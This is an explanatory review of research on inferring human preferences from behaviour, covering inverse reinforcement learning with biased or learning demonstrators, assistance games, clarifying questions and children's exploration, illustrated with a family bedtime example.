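Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what drivers fail to notice. In their model, a driver tracks only some of the objects on the road, because tracking each one takes effort. Habit also affects what a driver notices, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice. The researchers simulated a driver with this habit and gave the data to a standard IRL method, which could explain the driving only by adding a reward for ice. A driver simulated with the inferred reward was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the destination and largely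 avoided one of the two icy patches that the original driver often crossed.

Their own method recovered the habits of simulated drivers well in scenes based on real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. In a simpler test, it was less good at estimating how much drivers tended to ignore parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to them whatever their habits. The method assumes that the driver's reward is known and that drivers don't shift their attention during a trip, and it requires a list of possible biases. The researchers have not yet tested it on real drivers.

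How far ahead people plan can also vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning from such behaviour. It trains several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, then learns which planners best match people's choices in each situation. In data from 52 people crossing a simulated road, it predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for standard adversarial IRL. In data from 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, it was correct 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard method.

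These gains probably came mainly from the planning model, because the reward the method inferred was similar to the one the standard method inferred, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. The gains therefore don't show that the method is better at finding out what people want. Copying people's actions predicted them even better, at 69% and 79%. The method also assumes that all participants share one reward and that the researchers have chosen a suitable set of planning distances.

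The raters who help train chat assistants have biases too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β separately for each rater's response, instead of using one value for everyone or one for each question. If a question tends to trigger a bias, lowering β for the whole question also gives less weight to the raters who avoided the bias. Developers still need a way to tell which responses are biased.

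Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the opposite, that people chose well and the record is incomplete. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

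The method first fits one reward function to all the cases, then looks for the smallest adjustments to each case that make the person's actions look nearly optimal. In a navigation test, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined the route and 2.7 when two did. With real intensive-care records, it was 13.7 when the method used only the time and 5.6 when it used all the recorded measurements. Adding measurements that did little to help predict treatment hardly changed the average adjustment.

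The size of the adjustments therefore seems to be a useful warning that something is missing, but the method can't identify what. It also can't distinguish missing information from bad decisions. If a tired doctor chose the wrong treatment, the method would treat the mistake as evidence that the doctor knew something the records left out. It would similarly attribute every lapse by a tired parent to a hidden reason.

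*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several people, none of whom needs to be close to optimal. Someone has to set an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone is within their limit. Each new person can rule out more reward functions, so people with different strengths can complement one another, such as one parent who is good at bedtime and another who is good at meals.

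The researchers tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. The best policy's shortfall, when judged by the inferred reward, fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with all 20. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.56 to 0.55, because it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as things they wanted. The new method also did better when the researchers trained a language model on arithmetic examples from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools.

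The stated limits are the weak point, because limits that are too strict may rule out the true reward, and limits that are too loose leave many wrong rewards possible. When nobody knows the limits, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. That is practical for arithmetic, where the right answer is known, but much harder for a family, where someone would have to judge how far each parent's bedtime routine falls short of the best one.

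## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people value, and what asking adds

Methods that estimate people's biases and wants together all need a further assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits any reward function without some assumption about how people choose. They call whatever turns a person's wants into actions a planner, which covers skill, habit, bias and error. An observer sees only the actions and has to decide how much of them to attribute to the planner and how much to the reward.

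### One bedtime, three explanations

The father turns off the light at half past seven instead of reading a third story. The table gives three explanations, and what each would mean for an assistant whose job is to help him:

| How he chooses | Value to him of turning off the light | Value to him of a third story | How the assistant should help tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| He picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Get the light off on time |
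| He picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Keep the light on for a third story |
| He turns off the light whatever he wants | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |

All three rows predict the same act. The zeros in the bottom row could be any other numbers, since a father who ignores what he wants would turn off the light anyway. This is essentially the whole proof that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, since the planner can ignore the reward.

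The example of the peas and the pudding was ambiguous even to an observer with a correct human model, but watching an evening without pudding would have helped. Here, watching more evenings doesn't help. If the father reads a third story on the girl's birthday, the observer can again say that he picked the best option, the worst option, or the one he always picks on birthdays.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

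### Why the simplest explanation is not the true one

Scientists usually favour the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the father who picks the worst option, even though he sounds contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the father does is 10,000 lines long. Any planner and reward that fit his behaviour also reproduce it, so together they can't be much shorter. A planner that ignores his wants takes those 10,000 lines, plus a few to set the reward to zero everywhere. Another explanation, about as short, is that he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does, including forgetting the girl's lunch box. The true explanation also has to specify how tired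 he gets, how much the sofa tempts him and which of his acts are mistakes, which probably takes many more lines.

This last step is only probable, because Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples and not with a proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many details of this kind.

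Simplicity would not rule out the explanation that the father picks the worst option by his own values, even if a compact theory of the mind could one day generate all these details. A program needs only one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner to turn the true explanation into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple, however short the true one is.

### Assumptions that people already share

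An observer could rule out the implausible idea that a father is trying to make his evenings as bad as possible by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer needs an assumption of this kind. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice, and they hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient.

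People seem to use such assumptions every day. They often agree about what someone wanted and whether that person made a mistake, and five-year-olds can already distinguish what a puppet likes from what is merely convenient for it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Engineers could try to build the same assumptions into a machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models already learn from human text roughly how people use words such as "helpful", and propose adding this knowledge to a more structured model of how people decide.

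But people only partly share these assumptions, and agreement doesn't make them correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine built on its designers' assumptions may therefore misinterpret the behaviour of people from other cultures.

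Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more specific assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which is called resource rationality. A father who reads two stories every night out of habit saves himself the effort of deciding each evening. Someone who works hard at choosing the worst option doesn't fit this assumption. Resource rationality also gives an observer a reason to put more weight on choices people made after longer thought.

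Armstrong and Mindermann had considered an idea similar to resource rationality and thought it extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection applies to theories that explain biases by what helped our ancestors, but not obviously to one that explains them as ways to save effort today. Either way, resource rationality is a normative assumption that an observer can't derive from behaviour.

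### Learning people's mistakes from tasks with a known goal

When the father is hunting for his keys, his goal is obvious. An observer could learn from such cases what mistakes he tends to make, then allow for them when his goal is unclear. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, some discounted the future inconsistently, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors.

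A neural network learned how each kind of person planned. In one version, it trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, it knew none of the rewards but started out as a near-perfect planner, which builds in the assumption that people choose fairly well. The researchers then calculated how much reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on what the network had inferred:

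| What the observer assumed or learned | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| Learned biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned biases, starting from near-perfect planning | 85–86% |
| Learned biases with no starting assumption | −4% to 3% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from the theorem. Without a starting assumption, the inferred rewards were worthless, yet one of these networks predicted behaviour best. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72% of actions after the walls had moved, compared with 64% for the same method with the starting assumption. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with worthless inferred rewards.

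Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains from learning biases, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning model earned 98% of the maximum reward, and the network trained on known rewards earned about 87%. But the exact model earned only 9% when these people also made random errors. More precise networks would presumably make learning biases more attractive.

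The method also relies on people making the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have separate habits for separate tasks. How the father looks for his keys may be a poor guide to how he handles bedtime. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah added that it isn't clear how to formally define planning "the same" way in different situations.

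Tasks with a known reward can also be hard to find. Filan mentioned the economics trick of paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. This works in a laboratory, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for a child's decisions about bedtime. Shah said in the interview that the Boltzmann model now seemed fairly reasonable, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one, although it leads to wrong inferences when people make the same mistake every time.

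### Getting by without the exact reward

A helper may not need to know exactly what people want. Abbeel and Ng's driving program matched its expert's performance without finding the expert's true weights, and an assistant can keep a bedtime routine going without knowing why the father likes it. This is probably the best reply for familiar tasks, but it takes for granted that the routine is good, which is again an assumption about how well the father chooses.

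The reply is less helpful in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied AI agents that choose perfectly, given their beliefs, and whose goal the observer knows. They proved that past behaviour may still not determine what such an agent will do in a new situation, because the observer doesn't know how the agent believes the world works.

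One example is a medical AI that knows how well two treatments work in ordinary patients, but then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one account of the disease, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under another, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. Both accounts fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

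In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices, which could be enough to show that an agent won't do something dangerous. For the household, the result suggests caution when the girl has an illness her parents have never dealt with. Even if they clearly want her well, their past behaviour may not show what they would do.

### Wants that people do not endorse

Even if an observer overcame all these problems and knew exactly what drives the father's behaviour, the father might not want a machine to act on everything the observer had found. On some evenings he is too tired to say no to more cartoons, and regrets it later. He also calls his daughter down from the climbing frame sooner than he calls her male cousin, although he believes girls and boys should have the same freedom.

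A good model of human behaviour can explain the cartoons as weakness of will. The climbing frame is harder to interpret, because the father's behaviour may be a habit he would disown if he noticed it, or he may really want girls to be more careful. An observer that calls it a mistake is giving his stated belief more weight than his conduct, and his conduct can't justify that. If he were openly prejudiced, his belief and conduct would agree, and an accurate observer would learn the prejudice as one of his values. As with the bicycle thief, its designers would then have to decide whether it should act on what it had learned.

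One proposal is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more and had time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, as the father might if he found that cartoons made bedtime harder. It doesn't work when people have adapted their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or have deliberately taken up a new way of life, because neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed.

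Separating people's wants from their mistakes is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control from them. The father may agree that the cartoons were a mistake and still object if the assistant locks the television.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that general-purpose assistants shouldn't aim to satisfy a person's preferences, even preferences they have inferred correctly. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons. They describe a decision as three steps: judging the options by each value separately, weighing those judgements against one another where possible, and acting. A father deciding whether to read his daughter a third bedtime story might consider how tired she is, how much she would enjoy it and whether he promised.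 His choice shows only the result of weighing these considerations that night. If she is ill the next night, he may weigh them differently, and his past choices don't show how.

Others have since taken up this criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the methods are meant to reflect a range of views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, so it is unclear which should have authority. The father wants to have a quiet evening and to be a patient parent. An assistant that keeps his daughter busy all evening might help with the first but hinder the second.

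Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its role. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind a request and takes other people into account. They point out that the raters who train chat assistants already apply such standards. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and that judgement may differ from what they would want for themselves.

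Parts of this argument have good replies. A reward function can include more of the situation, such as a promise, and its weights can vary with the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate the standards for a good assistant, but someone would then have to collect and interpret people's judgements, which raises many of the same problems. They also accept that a good assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Their argument is therefore more convincing as a guide to what a system should do with the preferences it infers than as a reason not to infer them.

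### When the person can teach

Standard IRL assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped this assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each function it might be. Because both are scored by the same function, the person has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it.

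A person teaching a robot to help with coffee should do more than make it efficiently, because that leaves out much of what the robot needs to know. They should also show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been on the heat for too long. The robot, in turn, could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the point precisely with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51:

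| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would infer from this a strong preference for staples. By making one staple and one paperclip instead, the person gives up 0.02 in reward and gains 4.10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that doing a task as well as possible isn't always the best way to teach it, even to a robot that expects people to do so. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach also led to much better inferences than expert demonstrations.

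Learning only by watching can even leave a robot that people have no way to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the person must add a block at the side to get shape A, but can add one at the side or on top to get shape B, which needs both. Someone who ignores the robot would choose the side every time for A and half the time for B, so a block at the side can at most double the odds that the person wants A.

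If the robot's belief in A was 0.25, it rises to 0.4, and the robot builds B. The robot also builds B if the block goes on top. A person who wants A can't get it, however rational the robot assumes people to be.

A robot that expects to be taught avoids this problem. It infers that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that would clearly signal B, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning leads to the best joint strategy in a class of games where actions can distinguish the goals in this way.

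### Learning from corrections

An assistant can learn from correction much as a child does. When it makes a mistake, it creates a situation the person would have avoided, and the person's reaction shows what was wrong with the situation.

Researchers long considered assistance games too hard to solve except in very simple settings. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the computation much faster and allowed for people who aren't perfectly rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a person could have any of more than 10^400 possible goals. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked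 out the correct height and removed the others.

In a study, human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. Players using this assistant also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house than when they built alone. The setting suited the method, since each player had a blueprint and knew exactly what to build.

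### Asking, acting or waiting

Questions and corrections take people's time, so an assistant needs to know when they are worthwhile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on how much an answer is expected to improve what the assistant does next.

Suppose the home assistant is 70% sure that the parents want the hall light off at night. Getting it right is worth 10, getting it wrong is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts them. Acting at once is then worth 7 on average, while asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask.

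If the parents can easily correct a mistake, and doing so reduces the value of the result by 2, acting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4. The assistant should now act and let them correct it if necessary. It should still ask before throwing away the girl's drawings, because no correction would bring them back.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system in which a language model proposes what the user might want, simulates possible answers and compares the value of asking with that of acting. In tests on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more thinking alone didn't have the same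 effect.

These results show that a system can choose useful questions. They don't show that real people would give useful answers, because the user was played by another language model, with preferences the researchers had specified in advance.

### Answers need interpreting too

Answering a question is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies. A father who says that bedtime is always half past seven may mean it, may be saying what he thinks a good parent should say, or may want the assistant to stop asking. Questions help because people usually answer sincerely, but their sincerity is another assumption in the human model.

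A robot can also be wrong about whether someone is teaching. In the block example, suppose a quarter of people want shape A and the rest want B. The robot that only watches always builds B, so it is right 75% of the time. The table compares it with a robot that treats a block at the side as a signal for A:

| | People are teaching | People are not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The robot only watches | 75% | 75% |
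| The robot expects teaching | 100% | 62.5% |

The last figure is lower because half the people who want B put their block at the side without meaning anything by it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that mistaking someone for a teacher does more harm than failing to notice that they are teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot expecting teaching is more responsive to people's actions, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its assumption is wrong. This argument is reasonable for adults who use a system long enough to learn how it interprets them, but less convincing for someone who doesn't know that the robot is looking for signals.

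The choice of human model also mattered in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models by having each build houses alone. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of a house on average. The two models that assumed people choose almost optimally had finished about 80%, those that only copied people's actions 8–10%, and those that combined copying with planning 25–26%. Assistants trained with the combined models seemed to help best overall.

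Even with a good human model, the cooperative approach assumes that the person knows the reward function from the start. The Minecraft players did because they had a blueprint, but a father deciding how strict to be about bedtime doesn't have one, and his daughter is still finding out which foods she likes.

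## Inferring what a child wants while the child is still learning

A four-year-old often doesn't know yet what she wants, and much of what she does at home isn't an attempt to get what she likes best. The table gives five invented examples, each with the conclusion an observer would reach if it treated the act as a considered choice.

| What she is doing | Example | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
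| Exploring | She leaves a strawberry, which she likes, to try an olive | She prefers olives to strawberries |
| Pretending | She shuts her toy rabbit in a cupboard because it has been "naughty" | She dislikes the rabbit |
| Testing limits | She drops her spoon four times, watching her father each time | She wants the spoon on the floor |
| Imitating | She refuses mushrooms because her older cousin does | She dislikes the taste of mushrooms |
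| Choosing from what adults offer | She takes carrots when the only other choice is celery | Carrots are her favourite snack |

These acts do reveal something about what a child wants. The girl with the spoon probably wants to know what her father will do, and the girl who refuses mushrooms may want to be like her cousin. But an observer can infer these motives only if its candidate reward functions include them, so an observer that considers only rewards for foods and objects will miss them. Exploration is the easiest of the five to model formally, and several experiments have measured how it changes with age.

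### Children who leave a good thing

*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 281 people aged 5 to 55 who searched for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards. For each of their 25 choices, players could try a new tile or return to one they knew. With so few choices, it makes sense for players to search for a while and then keep returning to the best tile they had found.

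The five- and six-year-olds did better than chance, but they rarely chose the same tile twice in a row, even though the researchers had checked that the children knew this was allowed. Among children aged five to eight, average rewards fell towards the end of a round because they kept trying new tiles after finding good ones. They didn't find better tiles than older players did, despite the extra searching.

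An observer could try to allow for this by giving children a lower rationality parameter, β, which makes their choices more random. Giron and colleagues found that age changes more than randomness. Their model has three parts, and all of them change quickly in childhood before levelling off:

| Part of the model | Change during childhood | Levels off at about |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: how far a player expects one tile to predict others nearby | Rises | 13 years |
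| Exploration bonus: extra value a player gives a tile for being uncertain | Falls | 9 years |
| Random choice | Falls | 8 years |

A lower β can represent more random choice, but not a preference for uncertain options. Suppose a girl knows that one tile gives a reward of 0.8. She expects 0.5 from an unopened tile, but her uncertainty about it adds a bonus of 0.4. She therefore values the unopened tile at 0.9 and will usually choose it. Without the bonus, no value of β can reproduce this, because even at zero she would choose the known tile half the time. When the researchers removed the bonus from their model, the model could no longer reproduce the fall in the youngest players' rewards.

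The model also predicted young children's choices less well than adults', and the youngest players differed more from one another. Settings that fit the average five-year-old may therefore fit a particular five-year-old badly.

An unopened tile is both new and uncertain, so this game can't show which of the two attracts children. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, a 2023 study of 122 people aged 8 to 27, separated them. Players looked for coins in hiding places, some of which they had seen in earlier rounds. Each round had a different creature hiding the coins, so a familiar place could be as uncertain as a new one. The table shows what players chose when two places seemed about equally likely to hold a coin:

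| | Chose the newer place | Chose the more uncertain place |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Adolescents | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Adults | 58.3% | 41.9% |

People of all ages liked new places about equally, but adults avoided uncertain ones and children didn't. Children took longer over uncertain choices, so they seem to have noticed the uncertainty without letting it affect what they chose. An observer that used a model of adult choices would overestimate how much a child likes an uncertain option she chooses, because it would assume she had overcome a reluctance she doesn't have.

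Children may also leave something good because they misjudge how long it will last. *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood* (Harhen, Budiono and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 252 people aged 8 to 25 dug for gems on a series of planets. Each dig yielded on average 80% as much as the one before on a rich planet, and 20% as much on a poor one. Younger players left rich planets sooner than adults did. The researchers' model suggests that younger players treated all planets as one kind, and so expected the rich ones to run out faster than they did. An observer who saw a girl put down a toy early might conclude that she was bored with it, when she had expected it to stop being fun soon.

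Players on average stayed longer than was ideal, so the younger ones, who left earlier, were closer to the best strategy. Players of all ages took account of their uncertainty about what kind of planet they were on, whereas children in the coin game ignored uncertainty about where the coins were. An observer therefore can't measure a child's attitude to uncertainty in one activity and assume it applies in another.

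None of these three studies included children under five. The researchers also set the rewards, so unlike an observer at home, they could tell when a player passed up a better option.

### Twenty snacks

Suppose a girl can have an apple, a banana or a carrot each afternoon. An apple is worth 1 to her, a banana 0.8 and a carrot 0.3, but she has to try them to find out. She picks apple, banana, carrot, apple, banana, apple, and then apple fourteen times in a row.

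An observer that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would estimate the gap in reward between apples and bananas as follows:

inferred gap = ln(number of apples / number of bananas)

| | Apples | Bananas | Carrots | Inferred gap between apple and banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 choices | 3 | 2 | 1 | ln(3/2) = 0.41 |
| After 20 choices | 17 | 2 | 1 | ln(17/2) = 2.14 |

The girl's taste never changed, so the true gap stayed at 0.2, but the estimate got worse as the data accumulated. If she keeps picking apples, the estimate will reach 3.88 after a hundred choices and keep rising. The observer mistakes her growing certainty about her favourite for a stronger preference for apples.

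Discarding her first six choices as exploration would remove all the evidence about whether she prefers bananas to carrots, because the other fourteen show only that she likes apples best. But she made those six choices when she knew least about both foods.

### What an observer can learn from a learner

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell worked out in May 2026 what an observer can infer from someone like this girl, who sees her own rewards while the observer sees only her choices. They start from a standard measure called regret:

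regret = (number of choices × value of the best option) − total value of the options chosen

After six choices, the girl's total regret is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.1, from choosing two bananas and a carrot. The total stays at 1.1 while she picks apples, so her average regret per choice falls from 0.18 after six choices to 0.055 after twenty. A no-regret learner is someone whose average regret approaches zero as the number of choices grows. The definition doesn't specify how the person learns.

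If a person is a no-regret learner, an observer can find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. The guesses follow the girl's choices one step behind, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on them loses at most 1 more in total than she did. The observer's average loss therefore also approaches zero. For example, an observer that began by guessing carrots would lose 1.8 over the twenty days, within the limit of 2.1. Individual guesses can still be wrong, because a no-regret learner may keep trying other things occasionally, as long as this becomes rare enough.

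The observer can't count on learning the rest of the reward function. A girl who picks an apple every day from the first may love apples and dislike bananas and carrots, or she may like all three equally. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, and she has no regret in either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks to zero for every no-regret learner. When the apples run out, the observer has no idea whether to offer her a banana or a carrot.

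An observer can do better if the learner never completely stops choosing the other options. In the second model, the person applies the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed β, to their current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. With β = 1, a girl who learns this way would end up choosing apples 43% of the time, bananas 35% and carrots 21%. Counting her choices would give the right gaps between the rewards in the long run, since ln(43/35) is about 0.2 and her early, uninformed choices would matter less and less.

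The girl who ate fourteen apples in a row clearly isn't this kind of learner. Someone choosing with those probabilities would do that less than once in 100,000 tries. The counting rule fails for her because it assumes the wrong model of how she chooses.

Even for a Boltzmann learner, the guarantee applies only if the observer knows β and the person has already tried every option. It also weakens when the person rarely chooses one of the options. If carrots make up 5% of the choices, the limit on the error is at least 20 times looser than one based on the amount of data alone.

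Abdel Sadek and colleagues left two conjectures open. Both concern how well an observer could predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities, with the error measured by KL divergence and added up over T choices:

- With a single situation, they conjecture that some method keeps the total error within a constant multiple of β√(number of options × T).
- With several situations, they conjecture a limit of β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and options.

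In both cases, the average error would shrink to zero. Proving the conjectures would also guarantee that an observer could find a Boltzmann learner's best option. Another open question is whether the results hold when the same option gives a different reward each time, as strawberries do.

### When exploration gives more away

An observer can sometimes infer a person's rewards while that person is still exploring. Russell asked in his 1998 abstract whether this could be done "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that it can, when the observer knows how the person learns.

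For example, one common learning method tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls behind the best option's by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks each round, so the method drops much worse options early and slightly worse ones later. An observer that knows the margin can estimate how much worse each option was from when it was dropped, without seeing any rewards.

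The precision of the estimate depends on how much the person explores. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate for an option can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the person tried it. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tries.

Some learners explore a lot but reveal little about their preferences. Suppose a girl picks snacks at random for two weeks and then always chooses her favourite. Her random choices don't depend on how much she liked each snack, so an observer learns only which one she likes best. She is still a no-regret learner if the random period is short enough compared with the time that follows.

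This is consistent with the impossibility result, because Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the learning method, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't. That assumption is reasonable for software running a standard algorithm. For a child, the observer would have to know how strongly she generalises, how much she values uncertainty and how randomly she chooses, all of which change as she grows.

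### Helping someone who is still finding out

An assistant can't always wait until a child has made up her mind. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a system could help in the meantime. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option.
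2. The system sees the request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person finds out how good it was, but the system doesn't.

If a girl already knew what she liked and only slipped now and then, an assistant that served whatever she asked for most often would make only a limited number of mistakes. But the same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that bananas are fine, and the first strawberry she tries is sour. She keeps asking for bananas, so the assistant keeps serving them, and she never discovers that most strawberries are sweet. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen to someone who always asks for whatever has been best so far.

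The assistant can avoid the trap by serving what she requests most often, except that it occasionally serves each of the other options. It makes these exceptions less and less often. As long as she asks most often for whatever has been best on average, the average loss approaches zero.

The researchers also trained systems that could either choose for the person or let the person choose. These systems tended to give the person a variety of options first, then let the person choose for a while, and finally stick with the apparent favourite. A system that assumed the person already knew the best option did not start with a variety of options.

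In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, help from a system that ignored learning was worse than no help for four of the five types of learner. One type usually chose the option that had given the best rewards so far, and chose at random a tenth of the time. Help based on the right model of how it learned raised this learner's score by 2.1 points, while help that ignored learning lowered it by 4.0. Assuming the wrong kind of learning often did harm too, although usually less.

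Good learners weren't always the easiest to help. A simulated learner that repeated an option after a success and switched after a failure did poorly alone, but the system could infer from each request how the last option had turned out. With help, its regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone.

Children may be harder to help in this respect. In the tile game, players of all ages searched nearby after a good result and further away after a bad one, but this pattern was weakest in the youngest. Their next choice is therefore weaker evidence of how much they liked the last one. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, so we don't know how much a real child would gain from such an assistant. The assistant might also change what a child comes to like by choosing which foods she tries.

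### Hearing the child correctly

All these methods assume that the observer records each choice correctly, which is harder with young children. Speech recognition for this age group has improved a lot. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, a 2025 review, describes a system with a word error rate of 57.8% for children aged three to five in preschool classrooms. Of two more recent studies, one found a rate of 15% for both preschool children and adults, and the other found 18% for preschool children and 12% for adults.

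An error rate of 15% is still a problem for inferring wants. If each word were equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others, only about half of four-word sentences would be free of errors. An assistant that missed the second word when a child said "I don't want peas" would record the opposite of what the child meant.

Younger children's speech is much harder to understand. *BabAR* (2026) tested systems that transcribe individual speech sounds. Two existing systems made more than 120 errors for every 100 sounds in young children's speech. The rate can exceed 100 because transcribing sounds the child never made also counts as an error. Training on children's recordings cut the rate by more than 80 points, partly because the new system learned to ignore other voices and noise. Rates for adults reading aloud in quiet conditions are below 10.

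The assistant also has to know who is speaking. If a father says "no more peas" and the assistant attributes it to his daughter, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants, even if it transcribed every word correctly. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) uses an error rate that counts words credited to the wrong speaker as well as transcription errors. However, the researchers left out passages where people talk over each other, which are common at family dinners.

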